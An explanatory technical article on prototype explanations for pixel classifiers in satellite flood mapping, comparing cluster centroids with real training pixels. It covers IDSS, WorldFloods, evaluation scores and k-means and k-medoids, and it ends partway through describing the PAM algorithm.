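# Prototype explanations for pixel classifiers: cluster centroids or real training pixels

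## How a flood map can be made by comparing pixels with stored examples

A flood map shows which areas in a satellite image were under water when the satellite passed over. Emergency services use these maps to plan their response and later to estimate damage. Automatic methods commonly treat flood mapping as semantic segmentation, in which a model called a pixel-wise classifier assigns a class to every pixel.

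Pixels in images from optical satellites, which record reflected sunlight, are usually classed as land, water or cloud. *Towards global flood mapping onboard low cost satellites with machine learning* (Mateo-Garcia, Veitch-Michaelis and colleagues, 2021) includes cloud as a class because it hides the ground from an optical sensor. The paper's water class covers rivers and lakes as well as floodwater, so a user who wants only the flood has to subtract a map of permanent water. Cloud also makes a clear optical view at the right moment very unlikely, so *GEOID-Flood* (Chiriaco, Barco and colleagues, 2026) relies on radar for the images taken after a flood.

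The most accurate classifiers for this task are neural networks, but their decisions are hard to follow. One remedy is to store labelled examples, called prototypes, and label each new pixel according to the prototypes it most resembles. The user can then inspect the examples behind a decision.

### Thirteen measurements for each pixel

Sentinel-2 is a European series of satellites that records the land surface in 13 bands, each covering a limited range of wavelengths. According to NASA, one satellite passes over the same place every ten days, and two together do so every five days. The wavelengths and pixel sizes below are the ones the European Space Agency (ESA) publishes for Sentinel-2A.

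| Band | What it records | Central wavelength (nm) | Pixel size (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Coastal aerosol | 443 | 60 |
| 2, 3, 4 | Blue, green, red | 493, 560, 665 | 10 |
| 5, 6, 7 | Vegetation red edge | 704, 740, 783 | 20 |
| 8 | Near infrared | 833 | 10 |
| 8a | Narrow near infrared | 865 | 20 |
| 9 | Water vapour | 945 | 60 |
| 10 | Short-wave infrared, for thin high cloud | 1374 | 60 |
| 11, 12 | Short-wave infrared | 1614, 2202 | 20 |

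Mateo-Garcia and colleagues resampled the coarser bands to 10 metres by copying the nearest value. Each 10-metre pixel therefore has 13 band values, although a block of 36 neighbouring pixels can share one reading from a 60-metre band.

Water stands out most clearly beyond the visible range. Lee and Li (2026) explain in *Evaluating the Alignment Between GeoAI Explanations and Domain Knowledge* that water absorbs most near-infrared and short-wave infrared light, so flooded ground looks dark in those bands. Soil and vegetation reflect far more short-wave infrared. When Mateo-Garcia and colleagues left out bands 10 to 12 in a test on coarser, 80-metre images, their neural network's main score for water fell by almost five percentage points.

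The traditional method uses this physics directly. It calculates the normalised difference water index (NDWI) for each pixel as (green − near infrared) / (green + near infrared), and counts every pixel above a chosen threshold as water. Anyone can check the calculation, but a threshold that works in one region can fail in another because mud, debris and pollutants change the colour of floodwater.

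### What a U-Net computes, and why its weights explain little

A U-Net learns from labelled images and needs no hand-set threshold of this sort. *U-Net* (Ronneberger, Fischer and Brox, 2015) introduced the design for outlining cells and nerve tissue in microscope images. It is a convolutional network, in which each layer computes new numbers for a position from the numbers in a small window around it. The first half of the network repeatedly halves the resolution, so that each position summarises a wider area. The second half restores the resolution and, at every stage, brings back finer detail copied from the first half. The network can therefore use a pixel's surroundings while preserving its exact location.

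Near the end of the network, every pixel has a list of 64 numbers. The last layer takes weighted sums of these numbers to produce one score per class, and the pixel is labeled with the highest-scoring class.

Chiriaco and colleagues report that the segmentation networks U-Net and DeepLabV3+ still dominate flood-mapping benchmarks. In their own tests, foundation models, which are pretrained on large archives of Earth observation data, had a consistent but modest advantage over conventional networks.

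The U-Net that Mateo-Garcia and colleagues trained to map floods has about 7.8 million weights. Reading them all would not tell a user why the network labelled a particular pixel as water. Each weight multiplies one intermediate number in one layer. None of them stands for mud, shade or short-wave reflectance, and the label depends on a great many of them acting together. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, counts deep networks as black boxes because the functions they compute are too complicated for any human to comprehend. Rudin recommends building models that supply their own explanations, since a second model built to explain the first may misdescribe what it computes.

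Lee and Li trained several networks, including a U-Net, on the same flood images with the same configuration. They estimated how much each group of input bands contributed to each correctly labelled water pixel, and found that the contributions differed between networks. A user therefore cannot tell from a correct label alone which measurements produced it.

### From image patch to label

Interpretable deep semantic segmentation (IDSS) keeps nearly all of the U-Net but replaces its final step. It compares each pixel's 64 numbers with stored examples instead of passing them to a last layer of weights. Zhang, Angelov and colleagues, a team from Lancaster University and ESA, described the method in *An Interpretable Deep Semantic Segmentation Method for Earth Observation* (2022). A successor, IDSS+, is one stage of a larger system that searches series of images for floods, described in *IMAFD*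 (Zhang, Angelov and colleagues, 2024). Both versions follow the same sequence of steps.

The image first goes into the U-Net in patches of 256 by 256 pixels, about 2.6 kilometres on a side. Satellite scenes rarely divide evenly into such patches, so for IDSS the team discarded the leftover strips during training. For test images, they padded the edges, mapped each patch, joined the patches and cut off the padding.

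IDSS uses a U-Net that has already learned to separate land, water and cloud as a feature extractor. For each pixel, IDSS takes the 64 numbers that the U-Net's penultimate layer outputs, which form the pixel's latent vector, F. It then divides each vector by its length, so that all the vectors have length 1 and differ only in direction. Because the U-Net also uses the area around a pixel, two pixels with identical band values can have different latent vectors.

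The method then chooses prototypes for each class separately, using the labels of the training pixels. Within the water class, for instance, a clustering algorithm (k-means in IDSS, k-means or k-medoids in IDSS+) groups pixels with similar latent vectors, and each group yields one prototype labelled "water". Clear lakes and brown floodwater can therefore have separate prototypes. Each prototype has both a latent vector of 64 numbers, which the computer uses for comparison, and 13 band values, which a person can read.

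IDSS stores 500 prototypes for each class, and IDSS+ stores 100. The 1,500 prototypes in IDSS have 64 numbers each, or 96,000 in total. This matches the parameter count that Zhang and colleagues report for IDSS and compare with the U-Net's 7.79 million. The comparison favors IDSS because its count excludes the U-Net, which IDSS must run to compute latent vectors.

A new pixel passes through the same network, and IDSS measures its similarity to every prototype P:

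S = exp(−‖F − P‖²)

Here ‖F − P‖ is the straight-line distance between the two vectors. The similarity S is 1 when the vectors coincide and falls towards 0 as they move apart. IDSS+ uses the distance itself, which gives the same nearest prototypes for any given set of vectors because S always falls as distance grows.

Both versions then find the ten nearest prototypes, whatever their class, and give the pixel the most common label among them. This is the neighbour vote, with k = 10:

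L(F) = arg max over β of Σᵢ δ(β, lᵢ), for i = 1, …, 10

The symbol β stands for a class, and lᵢ is the label of the i-th nearest prototype. The term δ(β, lᵢ) equals 1 when that label is β and 0 otherwise. The sum is therefore the number of votes for class β, and "arg max" picks the class with the most votes.

### A vote with invented numbers

Suppose that latent vectors had two numbers instead of 64. A new pixel has F = (0.6, 0.8), and one of the water prototypes has P = (0.8, 0.6). They differ by 0.2 in each position, so the squared distance is 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.08 and the similarity is exp(−0.08), or 0.923. Repeating the sum for every prototype might give these ten as the nearest:

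| Rank | Class of prototype | Squared distance | Similarity S |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Land | 0.02 | 0.980 |
| 2 | Water | 0.04 | 0.961 |
| 3 | Water | 0.05 | 0.951 |
| 4 | Water | 0.08 | 0.923 |
| 5 | Land | 0.09 | 0.914 |
| 6 | Water | 0.10 | 0.905 |
| 7 | Water | 0.12 | 0.887 |
| 8 | Cloud | 0.15 | 0.861 |
| 9 | Water | 0.18 | 0.835 |
| 10 | Water | 0.20 | 0.819 |

Water has seven votes, land two and cloud one, so the pixel is classified as water. Similarity determines which ten prototypes vote but not how much each vote counts, so the closest prototype, which is land, has no more weight than the tenth. The formula also does not settle ties. If land and water had five votes each, a further rule would be needed.

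A user who wants to know why this pixel was classified as water can look at the seven water prototypes and the three from other classes. IDSS+ also maps the size of the majority as a measure of confidence.

### The WorldFloods data

Both versions depend on the WorldFloods dataset, which contains 424 flood maps covering 119 flood events between November 2015 and March 2019. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues assembled it from three sources: the Copernicus Emergency Management Service, the United Nations service UNOSAT and the Global Flood Inundation Map Repository.

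| Split | Flood events | Flood maps | Water pixels (%) | Land pixels (%) | Cloud pixels (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 108 | 407 | 2.70 | 43.24 | 50.25 |
| Validation | 6 | 6 | 8.33 | 76.72 | 13.27 |
| Test | 5 | 11 | 21.39 | 59.05 | 16.21 |

The remaining pixels are invalid. Analysts drew the water outlines by eye or checked outlines that software had produced, and a separate program marked the clouds. Most of the outlines came from radar images, but the Sentinel-2 image paired with them was often taken a few days later, and the water may have spread or drained in between. Some training pixels therefore have the wrong label, particularly in narrow streams, in partly flooded fields and along the edges of water and cloud. A real training pixel that becomes a prototype keeps its label, even if that label is wrong.

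The test maps are cleaner. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues chose only maps that analysts had drawn from the Sentinel-2 image itself, fixed minor errors, and removed other maps of the same floods from the training and validation splits. However, *Global flood extent segmentation in optical satellite images* (Portalés-Julià, Mateo-García and colleagues, 2023), which extended the dataset, lists the small test set among the original dataset's drawbacks, along with the low quality of several training maps.

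Training images contain sixteen times as much land as water, and more cloud than either. Mateo-Garcia and colleagues compensated for this imbalance by giving rare classes more weight when they trained the U-Net. IDSS and IDSS+ compensate again at the next stage by clustering each class separately, which gives water as many prototypes as land.

For one version of IDSS, Zhang and colleagues took all the prototypes from the six validation images. They describe this as training on six images, but that is true only of the prototypes, because the U-Net that supplied the latent vectors had already been trained on WorldFloods.

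### Counting right and wrong pixels

Overall accuracy is a poor guide because so little of the data is water. A model that never predicted water would be right about 97% of the training pixels when scored only on water versus non-water, but it would miss every flood.

Researchers instead count three outcomes for the water class. True positives (TP) are water pixels that the model labels as water. False positives (FP) are other pixels that it labels as water, and false negatives (FN) are water pixels that it misses. Two scores follow from these counts:

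Recall = TP / (TP + FN)

IoU = TP / (TP + FP + FN)

Recall is the share of the real water that the model finds. Intersection over union (IoU) is the area marked as water in both the prediction and the reference, divided by the area marked as water in either.

If 100 pixels in a 1,000-pixel image are water, and a model labels 120 pixels as water, 90 of them correctly, there are 90 true positives, 30 false positives and 10 false negatives. Recall is 90/100, or 90%, and IoU is 90/130, or 69%. A model that labelled the entire image as water would have a recall of 100% but an IoU of only 10%.

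Mateo-Garcia and colleagues put recall ahead of avoiding false alarms, because missing a flood does more harm than reporting one that didn't happen. They regard IoU as a good compromise when recall is above 94%. They found that a model with lower recall could have a high IoU and still miss entire water bodies in several scenes.

Their U-Net reached an IoU of 72.42% and a recall of 95.42% for water on the test maps, so about a quarter of the pixels it labelled as water were something else. NDWI scored an IoU of 39.99% with the common threshold of 0, and 65.12% with a threshold of −0.22, which the team tuned on the test data to get the best result from this baseline. For IDSS+, Zhang and colleagues also report mIoU, the mean of the IoU scores for land, water and cloud.

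### An average or a real pixel

The pipeline does not specify what to store for each group of training pixels. A centroid is the average of the group's members and is generally not a training pixel. A medoid is the member with the smallest total distance to the other members. A real-pixel prototype is any prototype that is an actual training pixel, with its own band values, label, place and date. For a group with the values 2, 3 and 10, the centroid is 5, which is not the value of any member, and the medoid is 3.

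IDSS stores centroids, which are averages of training pixels. In the 2024 paper, Zhang and colleagues object that a centroid gives the user no real training pixel to connect with a prediction. IDSS+ therefore offers real pixels as an option, with a small loss of accuracy.

The argument for averages is that each one summarises a whole group and depends little on the oddities of any single pixel. Supporters of real pixels can reply that a user can look one up, see where and when the satellite recorded it, and judge whether the likeness makes sense. A sceptic would doubt both kinds of explanation, because the U-Net still computes the latent vectors that determine which prototypes are near, and its millions of weights are no easier to read.

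## The case for cluster centroids

Supporters of centroids want each prototype to capture what a group of pixels has in common. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2022) argue in *Rethinking Semantic Segmentation* that a prototype should be typical of its class, and that clustering helps because it picks out the patterns that recur within a class and discards the details of single instances. One pixel of brown floodwater might include a floating tree or a strip of riverbank, but the average of several thousand such pixels shows what brown floodwater usually looks like.

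*Visual Recognition with Deep Nearest Centroids* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2022) also gives a practical reason for using centroids. A nearest-neighbour classifier that uses its whole training set as prototypes must store every example and search them all to classify a new one. The nearest example may also represent its class poorly. An ordinary network's last layer, by contrast, has a single list of weights for each class, which suits a class whose members all look alike. With several centroids per class, a model can cover the different forms a class takes without storing every member.

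### How k-means places its centroids

K-means divides a set of points into k clusters, where the user chooses k. It looks for the k centres that make this total as small as possible:

J = Σ ‖x − c(x)‖²

The sum runs over all the points x, and c(x) is the centre nearest to x. The classic procedure, Lloyd's algorithm, repeats two steps:

1. Assign each point to its nearest centre.
2. Move each centre to the mean of the points assigned to it.

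Neither step can increase J. In step 1 every point gets the closest centre available. Step 2 works because the mean has the least total squared distance to the members of its cluster. To see why, let m be the mean of n points and c any other position. Since x − c = (x − m) + (m − c), squaring and summing gives:

Σ‖x − c‖² = Σ‖x − m‖² + 2(m − c)·Σ(x − m) + n‖m − c‖²

Deviations from a mean add up to zero, so the middle term is zero. The last term is zero when c = m and positive everywhere else, so the total is smallest at the mean.

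For the values 2, 3 and 10, the mean is 5 and the squared distances from it add up to 9 + 4 + 25 = 38. Moving the centre to 3, the medoid, raises the total to 1 + 0 + 49 = 50. The increase of 12 matches the formula, which gives 3 × 2². The mean has the smaller total here only because the distances are squared. Plain distances add up to 10 from the mean and 8 from the medoid. Squaring gives distant members much more influence, so one outlier can pull a centroid a long way.

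The two steps repeat until the assignments stop changing. The final centres may be only a local optimum, so different starting centres could have led to a lower total. Finding the lowest possible total is NP-hard in general (Sculley, 2010, *Web-Scale K-Means Clustering*), so no known method does it quickly for every large dataset.

### Clustering pixels in small batches

Lloyd's algorithm goes through all the points before it moves any centre. A single patch of 256 by 256 pixels already has 65,536 of them, so each pass over a collection of satellite images takes a long time. IDSS therefore uses the mini-batch version that Sculley introduced. It begins with k randomly chosen points as centres, gives each centre a counter v set to zero, and then repeats three steps:

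1. Draw a small batch of points at random.
2. Find the nearest centre for each point in the batch, before any centre moves.
3. Take the points one by one. For each point x, add 1 to the counter of its centre c, then replace c with (1 − 1/v)c + (1/v)x.

Step 3 computes a running average. If a centre receives the values 2, 3 and 10 in turn, their weights are 1, 1/2 and 1/3, and the centre moves to 2, then 2.5, then 5. The first point replaces the random starting position. After v points, the centre is their mean. Some of those points may have arrived early, when the centres were elsewhere, so the result only approximates the mean of the final cluster.

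Sculley tested the method on 781,265 text documents, with batches of 1,000 and with 3, 10 and 50 clusters. It came close to the full algorithm's best result several orders of magnitude faster, and it found better centres than a version that updates after every point. Tang and Monteleoni (2017), in *Convergence Rate of Stochastic k-means*, later proved that under general conditions the method approaches a local optimum at a rate of 1/t, where t is the number of iterations. IDSS needs 500 clusters per class, ten times the largest number in Sculley's test.

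### One cluster, two averages

A centroid of latent vectors is a list of 64 numbers that a flood analyst cannot interpret. Zhang and colleagues solved this by keeping each pixel's 13 band values alongside its latent vector. The latent vectors alone determine which cluster a pixel joins, but whenever k-means averages the latent vectors of a cluster, IDSS also averages the band values of the same pixels.

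Suppose that a water cluster has three pixels, with blue reflectances of 0.08, 0.10 and 0.12 and near-infrared reflectances of 0.03, 0.05 and 0.04. The averages are 0.10 and 0.04, and IDSS can print the centroid as a rule:

IF (blue ~ 0.10) AND (near infrared ~ 0.04) AND … THEN water

The ~ sign means "is similar to", and the full rule has 13 terms, one for each band. An analyst who knows that water is dark in the near infrared can immediately see whether the rule is plausible. Zhang and colleagues present this as an improvement on the method of Zhou and colleagues, whose prototypes exist only in latent space.

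Each class has 500 such rules, which the team joins with OR into one large rule. The large rule has 6,500 terms, though the team calls it easy to interpret. A person could realistically read the ten rules nearest to a particular pixel, but not the whole set.

IDSS assigns labels by comparing latent vectors, not by testing pixels against the printed rule. The band averages in the rule only describe the cluster that the comparison found. A pixel could match all 13 averages closely and still get a different label, because its latent vector also depends on its surroundings. The averages can also mislead when the members of a cluster differ. If half are bright in a short-wave infrared band and half are dark, the rule shows a middling value that none of them has. Printing each band's spread next to its average would reveal this.

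The rule and the test would be the same if the system clustered the band values directly, which the design of IDSS allows. The 2022 paper includes one method that works on band values, xDNN. This earlier prototype classifier, by two of the same researchers, looks for peaks in the data distribution instead of using k-means. Its scores give some idea of what is lost without a U-Net.

### The results of 2022

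Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of IDSS on the 11 WorldFloods test maps. The versions differ in how many images supplied the prototypes.

| Method | Water IoU (%) | Water recall (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IDSS, prototypes from 6 images | 73.10 | 93.35 |
| IDSS, prototypes from 206 images | 70.03 | 96.11 |
| U-Net | 72.42 | 95.42 |
| xDNN on band values, clouds removed first | 71.50 | 90.27 |
| NDWI, threshold −0.22 | 65.12 | 95.75 |

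No single version of IDSS outperforms the other methods on both measures, although Zhang and colleagues concluded that IDSS does. The six-image version has the highest IoU but misses 6.65% of the water, compared with 4.58% for the U-Net. Its recall is also below the 94% that Mateo-Garcia and colleagues wanted before they would rely on IoU. The 206-image version finds the most water, but its two scores imply that about 28% of the pixels it labels as water are something else, compared with 25% for the U-Net and 23% for the six-image version.

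The six-image result suggests that a few labelled images are enough to choose prototypes once a trained network is available. It does not show that six images are enough to build a flood mapper, because the U-Net had already been trained on WorldFloods.

IDSS also doesn't save any storage, since its 96,000 parameters come on top of the U-Net's. It can drop only the U-Net's last layer, which has 192 weights for three classes, so the complete system stores about 1% more numbers than the U-Net alone. This matters because the team hopes to help small satellites with limited power and bandwidth.

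These results are now mainly of historical interest. In the 2024 comparison, Zhang and colleagues reported a water IoU of 74.52% for IDSS+ with k-means and 72.95% for the U-Net. They attribute the improvement mainly to cleaner maps with fewer stray pixels.

### Centroids inside the training loop

IDSS computes its centroids after the network has finished training. Zhou and colleagues made centroids part of the training, so that the network learns latent vectors that cluster well. Deep Nearest Centroids (DNC), by Wang and colleagues, builds on this work with nearly the same method and also classifies whole images. Both methods remove the network's last layer and give each pixel the class of its nearest centroid, with ten centroids per class for segmentation.

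The difficulty is that every training step changes the network and therefore all the latent vectors. Clustering the entire training set again after each step would take far too long. Both methods work only with the current batch of images:

1. The network computes a latent vector for every pixel in the batch.
2. Within each class, a clustering step matches pixels to the centroids they most resemble, while spreading them evenly so that one centroid cannot take them all. The Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm does this by repeatedly rescaling the rows and columns of a table of similarities.
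3. Training adjusts the network's weights so that pixels move closer to centroids of their own class and away from those of other classes.
4. Each centroid p moves slightly towards x̄, the mean of the pixels that it received from the batch: p ← μp + (1 − μ)x̄.

In the method of Zhou and colleagues, matching 10,000 pixels to ten centroids takes 2.5 milliseconds.

In step 4, μ is the momentum coefficient. Both teams set it to 0.999, so each batch contributes 0.1% of the new centroid, and an old value loses half its weight after about 700 batches. In Sculley's algorithm, the weight of a new point, 1/v, keeps shrinking, which works well when the points are fixed. Here the latent vectors keep changing, and a constant weight gradually reduces the influence of outdated values.

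Zhou and colleagues tried the method on four existing networks. The mIoU rose by 0.6 to 1.2 percentage points on ADE20K, a set of everyday scenes with 150 classes, by 0.6 to 1.0 points on the street scenes of Cityscapes, and by 0.8 to 1.5 points on the varied photographs of COCO-Stuff.

Wang and colleagues tested three networks that had first learned to classify ImageNet photographs. In the table, "DNC for segmentation" means that centroids replaced only the last layer of the segmentation network. "DNC throughout" means that the earlier ImageNet training also used centroids.

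| Network | Dataset | Ordinary last layer, mIoU (%) | DNC for segmentation, mIoU (%) | DNC throughout, mIoU (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCN | ADE20K | 39.9 | 41.1 | 42.3 |
| DeepLabV3 | ADE20K | 44.1 | 45.0 | 45.7 |
| UperNet | ADE20K | 48.0 | 48.6 | 50.5 |
| FCN | Cityscapes | 75.6 | 76.7 | 77.5 |
| DeepLabV3 | Cityscapes | 78.1 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| UperNet | Cityscapes | 79.8 | 80.5 | 80.9 |

Using DNC throughout helped most. An ordinary network has to discard its last layer when it moves to a task with different classes, but a DNC network has no such layer, so it keeps everything it has learned. DNC can also use real training images in place of averages, with a small loss of accuracy.

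The gains are consistent but small compared with the differences between teams' training runs. FCN with an ordinary last layer and the same ResNet-101 backbone scored 75.6% on Cityscapes in the DNC paper and 78.1% in the paper by Zhou and colleagues. That 2.5-point gap is larger than any gain from DNC on Cityscapes.

It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from averaging. In the closest comparison, Zhou and colleagues gave a network ten prototypes per class and either computed them as averages or learned them as ordinary weights. Averages scored 46.4% on ADE20K and learned weights scored 45.7%. With a larger set of 847 classes, the scores were 19.4% and 17.7%.

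However, the version with averages also had two extra training goals. One made each pixel resemble its own centroid more than any other, including others of the same class, and the other reduced the remaining distance to that centroid. With the usual classification goal alone, averages scored 45.0% on the 150 classes, below the free weights. The advantage therefore seems to come mostly from how centroids help organise the latent space during training. IDSS computes its centroids after training, so it does not get this benefit.

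### Segmentation models since 2025

Several centres per class are especially useful for satellite and aerial images, where members of one class can look very different. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (not the IDSS team) designed CenterSeg for such images and describe it in *Center-guided Classifier for Semantic Segmentation of Remote Sensing Images* (2025). CenterSeg divides each image's grid of latent vectors into a few blocks and averages the pixels of each class within each block. It then matches these local averages to the class's prototypes and updates the prototypes with momentum.

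Matching a few local averages takes less memory than matching every pixel. In a test on LoveDA, a set of high-resolution images of three Chinese cities and their surroundings, CenterSeg used 5.6 gigabytes, while the method of Zhou and colleagues used 8.5. CenterSeg also had a higher mIoU, at 52.3% compared with 51.8% for Zhou's method and 51.2% for the same network with an ordinary last layer. Across seven networks, CenterSeg raised the LoveDA score by 0.8 to 3.3 points.

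New systems still use momentum updates. *Hyperspectral Smoke Segmentation via Mixture of Prototypes* (2026) keeps separate prototypes for every class and every spectral band, and matches pixels to them with the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm. But these prototypes are centres of learned features, so they could not be printed as reflectance values, as the rules in IDSS are. *Bootstrap Your Own AV-Proxies* (2026), which uses sound to help segment video, adjusts the strength of each update according to how pixels are distributed among the classes.

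Other recent work uses several prototypes per class but does not compute them as averages. *CRISP* (2026) points out that roofs of different materials have very different spectra, so a single prototype for "building" is a poor fit. It also argues that a separate clustering stage complicates training, and its prototypes are ordinary weights that the network learns. *Optimal Transport Metric Learning for Feature Alignment in Partially Supervised Segmentation* (2026), which deals with organs in medical scans, starts with random prototypes and pulls them towards the centroids of their class during training. Recent practice therefore supports having several prototypes per class more clearly than it supports making them averages.

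### Noise and wrong labels

Averaging reduces random error. If the noise in each pixel is independent and has standard deviation σ, the noise in the average of n pixels is σ/√n, so averaging 400 pixels reduces the noise to one twentieth. The real reduction is smaller because neighbouring pixels share errors. Thin haze can affect a whole area, and a single reading from a 60-metre band fills 36 pixels.

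Some experimental evidence supports averaging over many batches. Wang and colleagues scored 42.7% on ADE20K with a momentum coefficient of 0, which makes each centroid the mean of the latest batch alone, and 44.3% with a coefficient of 0.999, which averages over many batches. Zhou and colleagues found a similar difference, 44.9% against 46.4%. Slow updates also give the network a steadier target, so noise reduction may explain only part of the improvement.

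Scattered label errors do little harm to the centroid of a large cluster. If 5% of the pixels in a water cluster are really land, the centroid moves 5% of the way from the mean of the true water pixels towards the mean of the land pixels. A pixel picked at random from the same cluster would have a 5% chance of being land mislabelled as water.

K-means does not always group mislabeled pixels with correctly labeled ones. Land pixels labeled "water" often have latent vectors typical of land, far from those of real water. With 500 clusters for the water class, these pixels can form their own clusters. Each centroid then averages land pixels but counts as evidence for water. Averaging thus offers little protection against errors that recur in the same kind of place, such as narrow streams or the edges of clouds.

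The IDSS results do not show how well the protection works in practice. Prototypes from 206 training images gave a lower IoU than prototypes from the six validation images. Several low-quality training maps may have contributed, but the two sets of images also differ in other ways.

One remedy is to filter the pixels before averaging. *Open-World Semantic Segmentation with Sensitivity Modeling* (2026), on urban driving scenes, computes each class average only from pixels where the network's prediction matches the label. This would exclude a land pixel labelled "water" if the network classified it as land. The filter also removes correctly labelled pixels that the network misclassifies, so the averages may represent only the easy cases.

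### Keeping training records private

A centroid does not show any single training record, which is an advantage when the data are confidential. In *IDEAL*, a framework for prototype-based image classifiers, Angelov, Kangin and Zhang warn that showing prototypes to users may be unethical or illegal, notably in medicine. A real prototype might be part of an identifiable patient's scan, whereas an average over hundreds of patients reveals much less about any of them.

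The privacy that a centroid provides depends on the size of its cluster. The centroid of a cluster with one member is that member, and k-means doesn't prevent such clusters. Angelov and colleagues also note that a system can trace a prediction from a centroid back to the members of its cluster. If the system shows those members to the user, the privacy is lost.

The argument matters little for IDSS, because anyone can download Sentinel-2 images. It would matter more for a flood mapper trained on confidential aerial surveys or on commercial images whose licence forbids republication.

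## The case for real training pixels

Averaging hides the individual records a model learned from, which is a loss for anyone who wants to see them. Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, argue that a specialist can learn more from a few well-chosen examples than from a mathematically optimal blend of the whole dataset. In medicine, for instance, each prototype would be an actual patient. More fundamentally, they point out that an average may describe nothing that exists.

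### Blurred digits and average faces

Bien and Tibshirani compared centroids with real examples using 7,291 small grey images of handwritten digits from US ZIP codes. They ran k-means with ten clusters for each digit and set the 100 centroids against roughly 100 original images selected by their own method. The originals were sharper and more varied. Some people write a 7 with a serif and others don't, so averaging the two produces a faint serif that nobody writes.

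Combining faces or words causes similar problems. Cosentino, Balestriero and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretable Image Clustering via Diffeomorphism-Aware K-Means*, note that the average of one person's face over several poses is not a recognisable picture of that person. Bien and Tibshirani point out that a weighted sum of hundreds of English words means very little. For this reason, Tan, Hooker and Wells (2016), in *Tree Space Prototypes*, took all their prototypes from the training set. Poché, Hervier and Bakkay (2023), in *Natural Example-Based Explainability*, note more generally that a real example is plausible by definition, whereas artificial examples of complex data such as images are often unrealistic.

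The argument is weaker for the band values of a single satellite pixel. Averaged digits blur because their strokes fall in different places, which can't happen with a pixel's 13 band values. If half of a pixel's area is clear water and half is muddy, the satellite records something close to the average of the two, so an averaged spectrum can be realistic. The argument is stronger in latent space, where the average of two vectors may not match any vector the U-Net would compute from an image.

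Supporters of centroids can also cite Cosentino and colleagues, whose version of k-means bends each image to fit the centroid before averaging and produces much sharper centroids. This suggests that averaging in an unsuitable space causes the blurring, and that a better space can reduce it.

### The average of unit-length vectors

The latent vectors in IDSS all have length 1, so they lie on a sphere. Their average lies inside it. If a cluster has n members x with mean m, then

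1 − ‖m‖² = (1/n) Σ‖x − m‖²

This follows from expanding the squares on the right and using the fact that every x has length 1. The right-hand side is positive unless all the members are identical, so m is shorter than 1 and no pixel can produce it. The centroid gets shorter as the cluster gets more scattered. For example, the average of (0.6, 0.8) and (0.8, 0.6) is (0.7, 0.7), which has length 0.99, while the average of (1, 0) and (0, 1), which are farther apart, has length 0.71.

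A centroid's length also affects which prototype is nearest. The squared distance from a pixel's vector to a centroid of length r, at an angle θ, is 1 + r² − 2r cos θ. If r is 0.7, a pixel pointing in exactly the same direction has a squared distance of 0.09 and a similarity of 0.914, although a perfect match should score 1. A pixel at an angle of 60° has a squared distance of 0.79 from the centroid, but 1.00 from a real pixel that points the same way as the centroid. Scattered clusters therefore have an advantage when IDSS labels a pixel that closely resembles none of the prototypes.

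Stretching each centroid back to length 1 easily repairs the fault. Cosentino and colleagues require their centroids to have this length, and Wang, Liu and colleagues keep their prototypes at the same length in *Learning Support and Trivial Prototypes for Interpretable Image Classification*. A pixel could have the same vector as a stretched centroid, although probably no training pixel does. The problem may not arise in IDSS+, because Zhang and colleagues describe the division by length only for IDSS.

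### The price of choosing a member

The mean has the smallest total squared distance to the members of its cluster, and the formula behind that fact also gives the price of storing a real pixel instead. For any point p,

Σ‖x − p‖² = Σ‖x − m‖² + n‖p − m‖²

Take a cluster with the values 1, 2 and 6, whose mean is 3:

| Prototype p | Squared distances to 1, 2 and 6 | Total | Excess over the mean, 3(p − 3)² |
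|---|---|---|---|
| 3 (the mean) | 4, 1, 9 | 14 | 0 |
| 1 | 0, 1, 25 | 26 | 12 |
| 2 | 1, 0, 16 | 17 | 3 |
| 6 | 25, 16, 0 | 41 | 27 |

The best real value is 2, which costs 17, or 21% more than the mean.

Replacing the mean with the best member of the cluster at most doubles the sum of squared distances. Let J be the sum for the mean, and let p be each of the n members in turn. The first term on the right is always J. The second term, averaged over the n members, is Σ‖p − m‖², which is also J. The members' sums therefore average 2J, and the smallest can't exceed the average. In the example, J is 14, and the three members have sums of 26, 17 and 41, which average 28.

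When all members of a cluster are equally far from the mean, as in a cluster of two points, replacing the mean with the best member exactly doubles the total squared distance to the members. Clusters with many dimensions come closer to this doubling than the example suggests, because few members lie near the middle in every dimension at once. In a cluster of 1,000 points whose 64 coordinates are independent and normally distributed with equal variance, the total for the best member is typically about 1.5 times the total for the mean. Real latent vectors probably vary in fewer independent directions, which would make the increase smaller.

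Bien and Tibshirani's method can also choose prototypes from a list that includes k-means centroids, and they report that this seems to help most with high-dimensional data. Using a centroid gives the user a better fit but loses the method's main attraction, which is that each prototype is a real example.

A higher clustering cost doesn't necessarily mean more wrong labels, because a water prototype can be off-center in its cluster and still be closer to water pixels than any land prototype is.

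### The member nearest each centroid

The simplest way to obtain real prototypes is to finish k-means first and then replace its averages:

1. Cluster the latent vectors of one class with k-means.
2. Measure the distance from each centroid to every member of its cluster.
3. Keep the closest member, with its own latent vector, band values and label, and discard the centroid.

Each training pixel belongs to one cluster, so step 2 needs only one distance per pixel. The method is therefore practical wherever mini-batch k-means is.

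This choice is also the best one for squared distance. In the formula above, p appears only in the term n‖p − m‖², so the member nearest the mean always has the lowest total. Plain distance can give a different answer. The values 0, 0, 0, 3 and 7 have a mean of 2, and the member nearest to it is 3:

| Prototype | Total squared distance | Total plain distance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 58 | 10 |
| 3 | 43 | 13 |

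The medoid, the member with the smallest total plain distance to the others, is 0. Three of the five members have this value, so most people would call it typical. The value 3 is nearest the mean only because the outlier, 7, raises the mean. Choosing the real pixel nearest the k-means centroid ensures that the prototype exists, but outliers can still affect which pixel is chosen.

### Medoids by swapping

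K-medoids avoids averages altogether. It looks for the k training points that minimise the sum of the distances from every point to the nearest chosen one. Finding the best set is NP-hard, so programs use approximations. The best known, Partitioning Around Medoids (PAM), starts with k training points as medoids and improves them by swapping:

1. Assign every point to its nearest medoid and add up the distances.
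2. For each medoid and each other point, calculate what the total would be if the two changed roles.
3. Make the swap that lowers the total most, and reassign the points.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no swap lowers the total.

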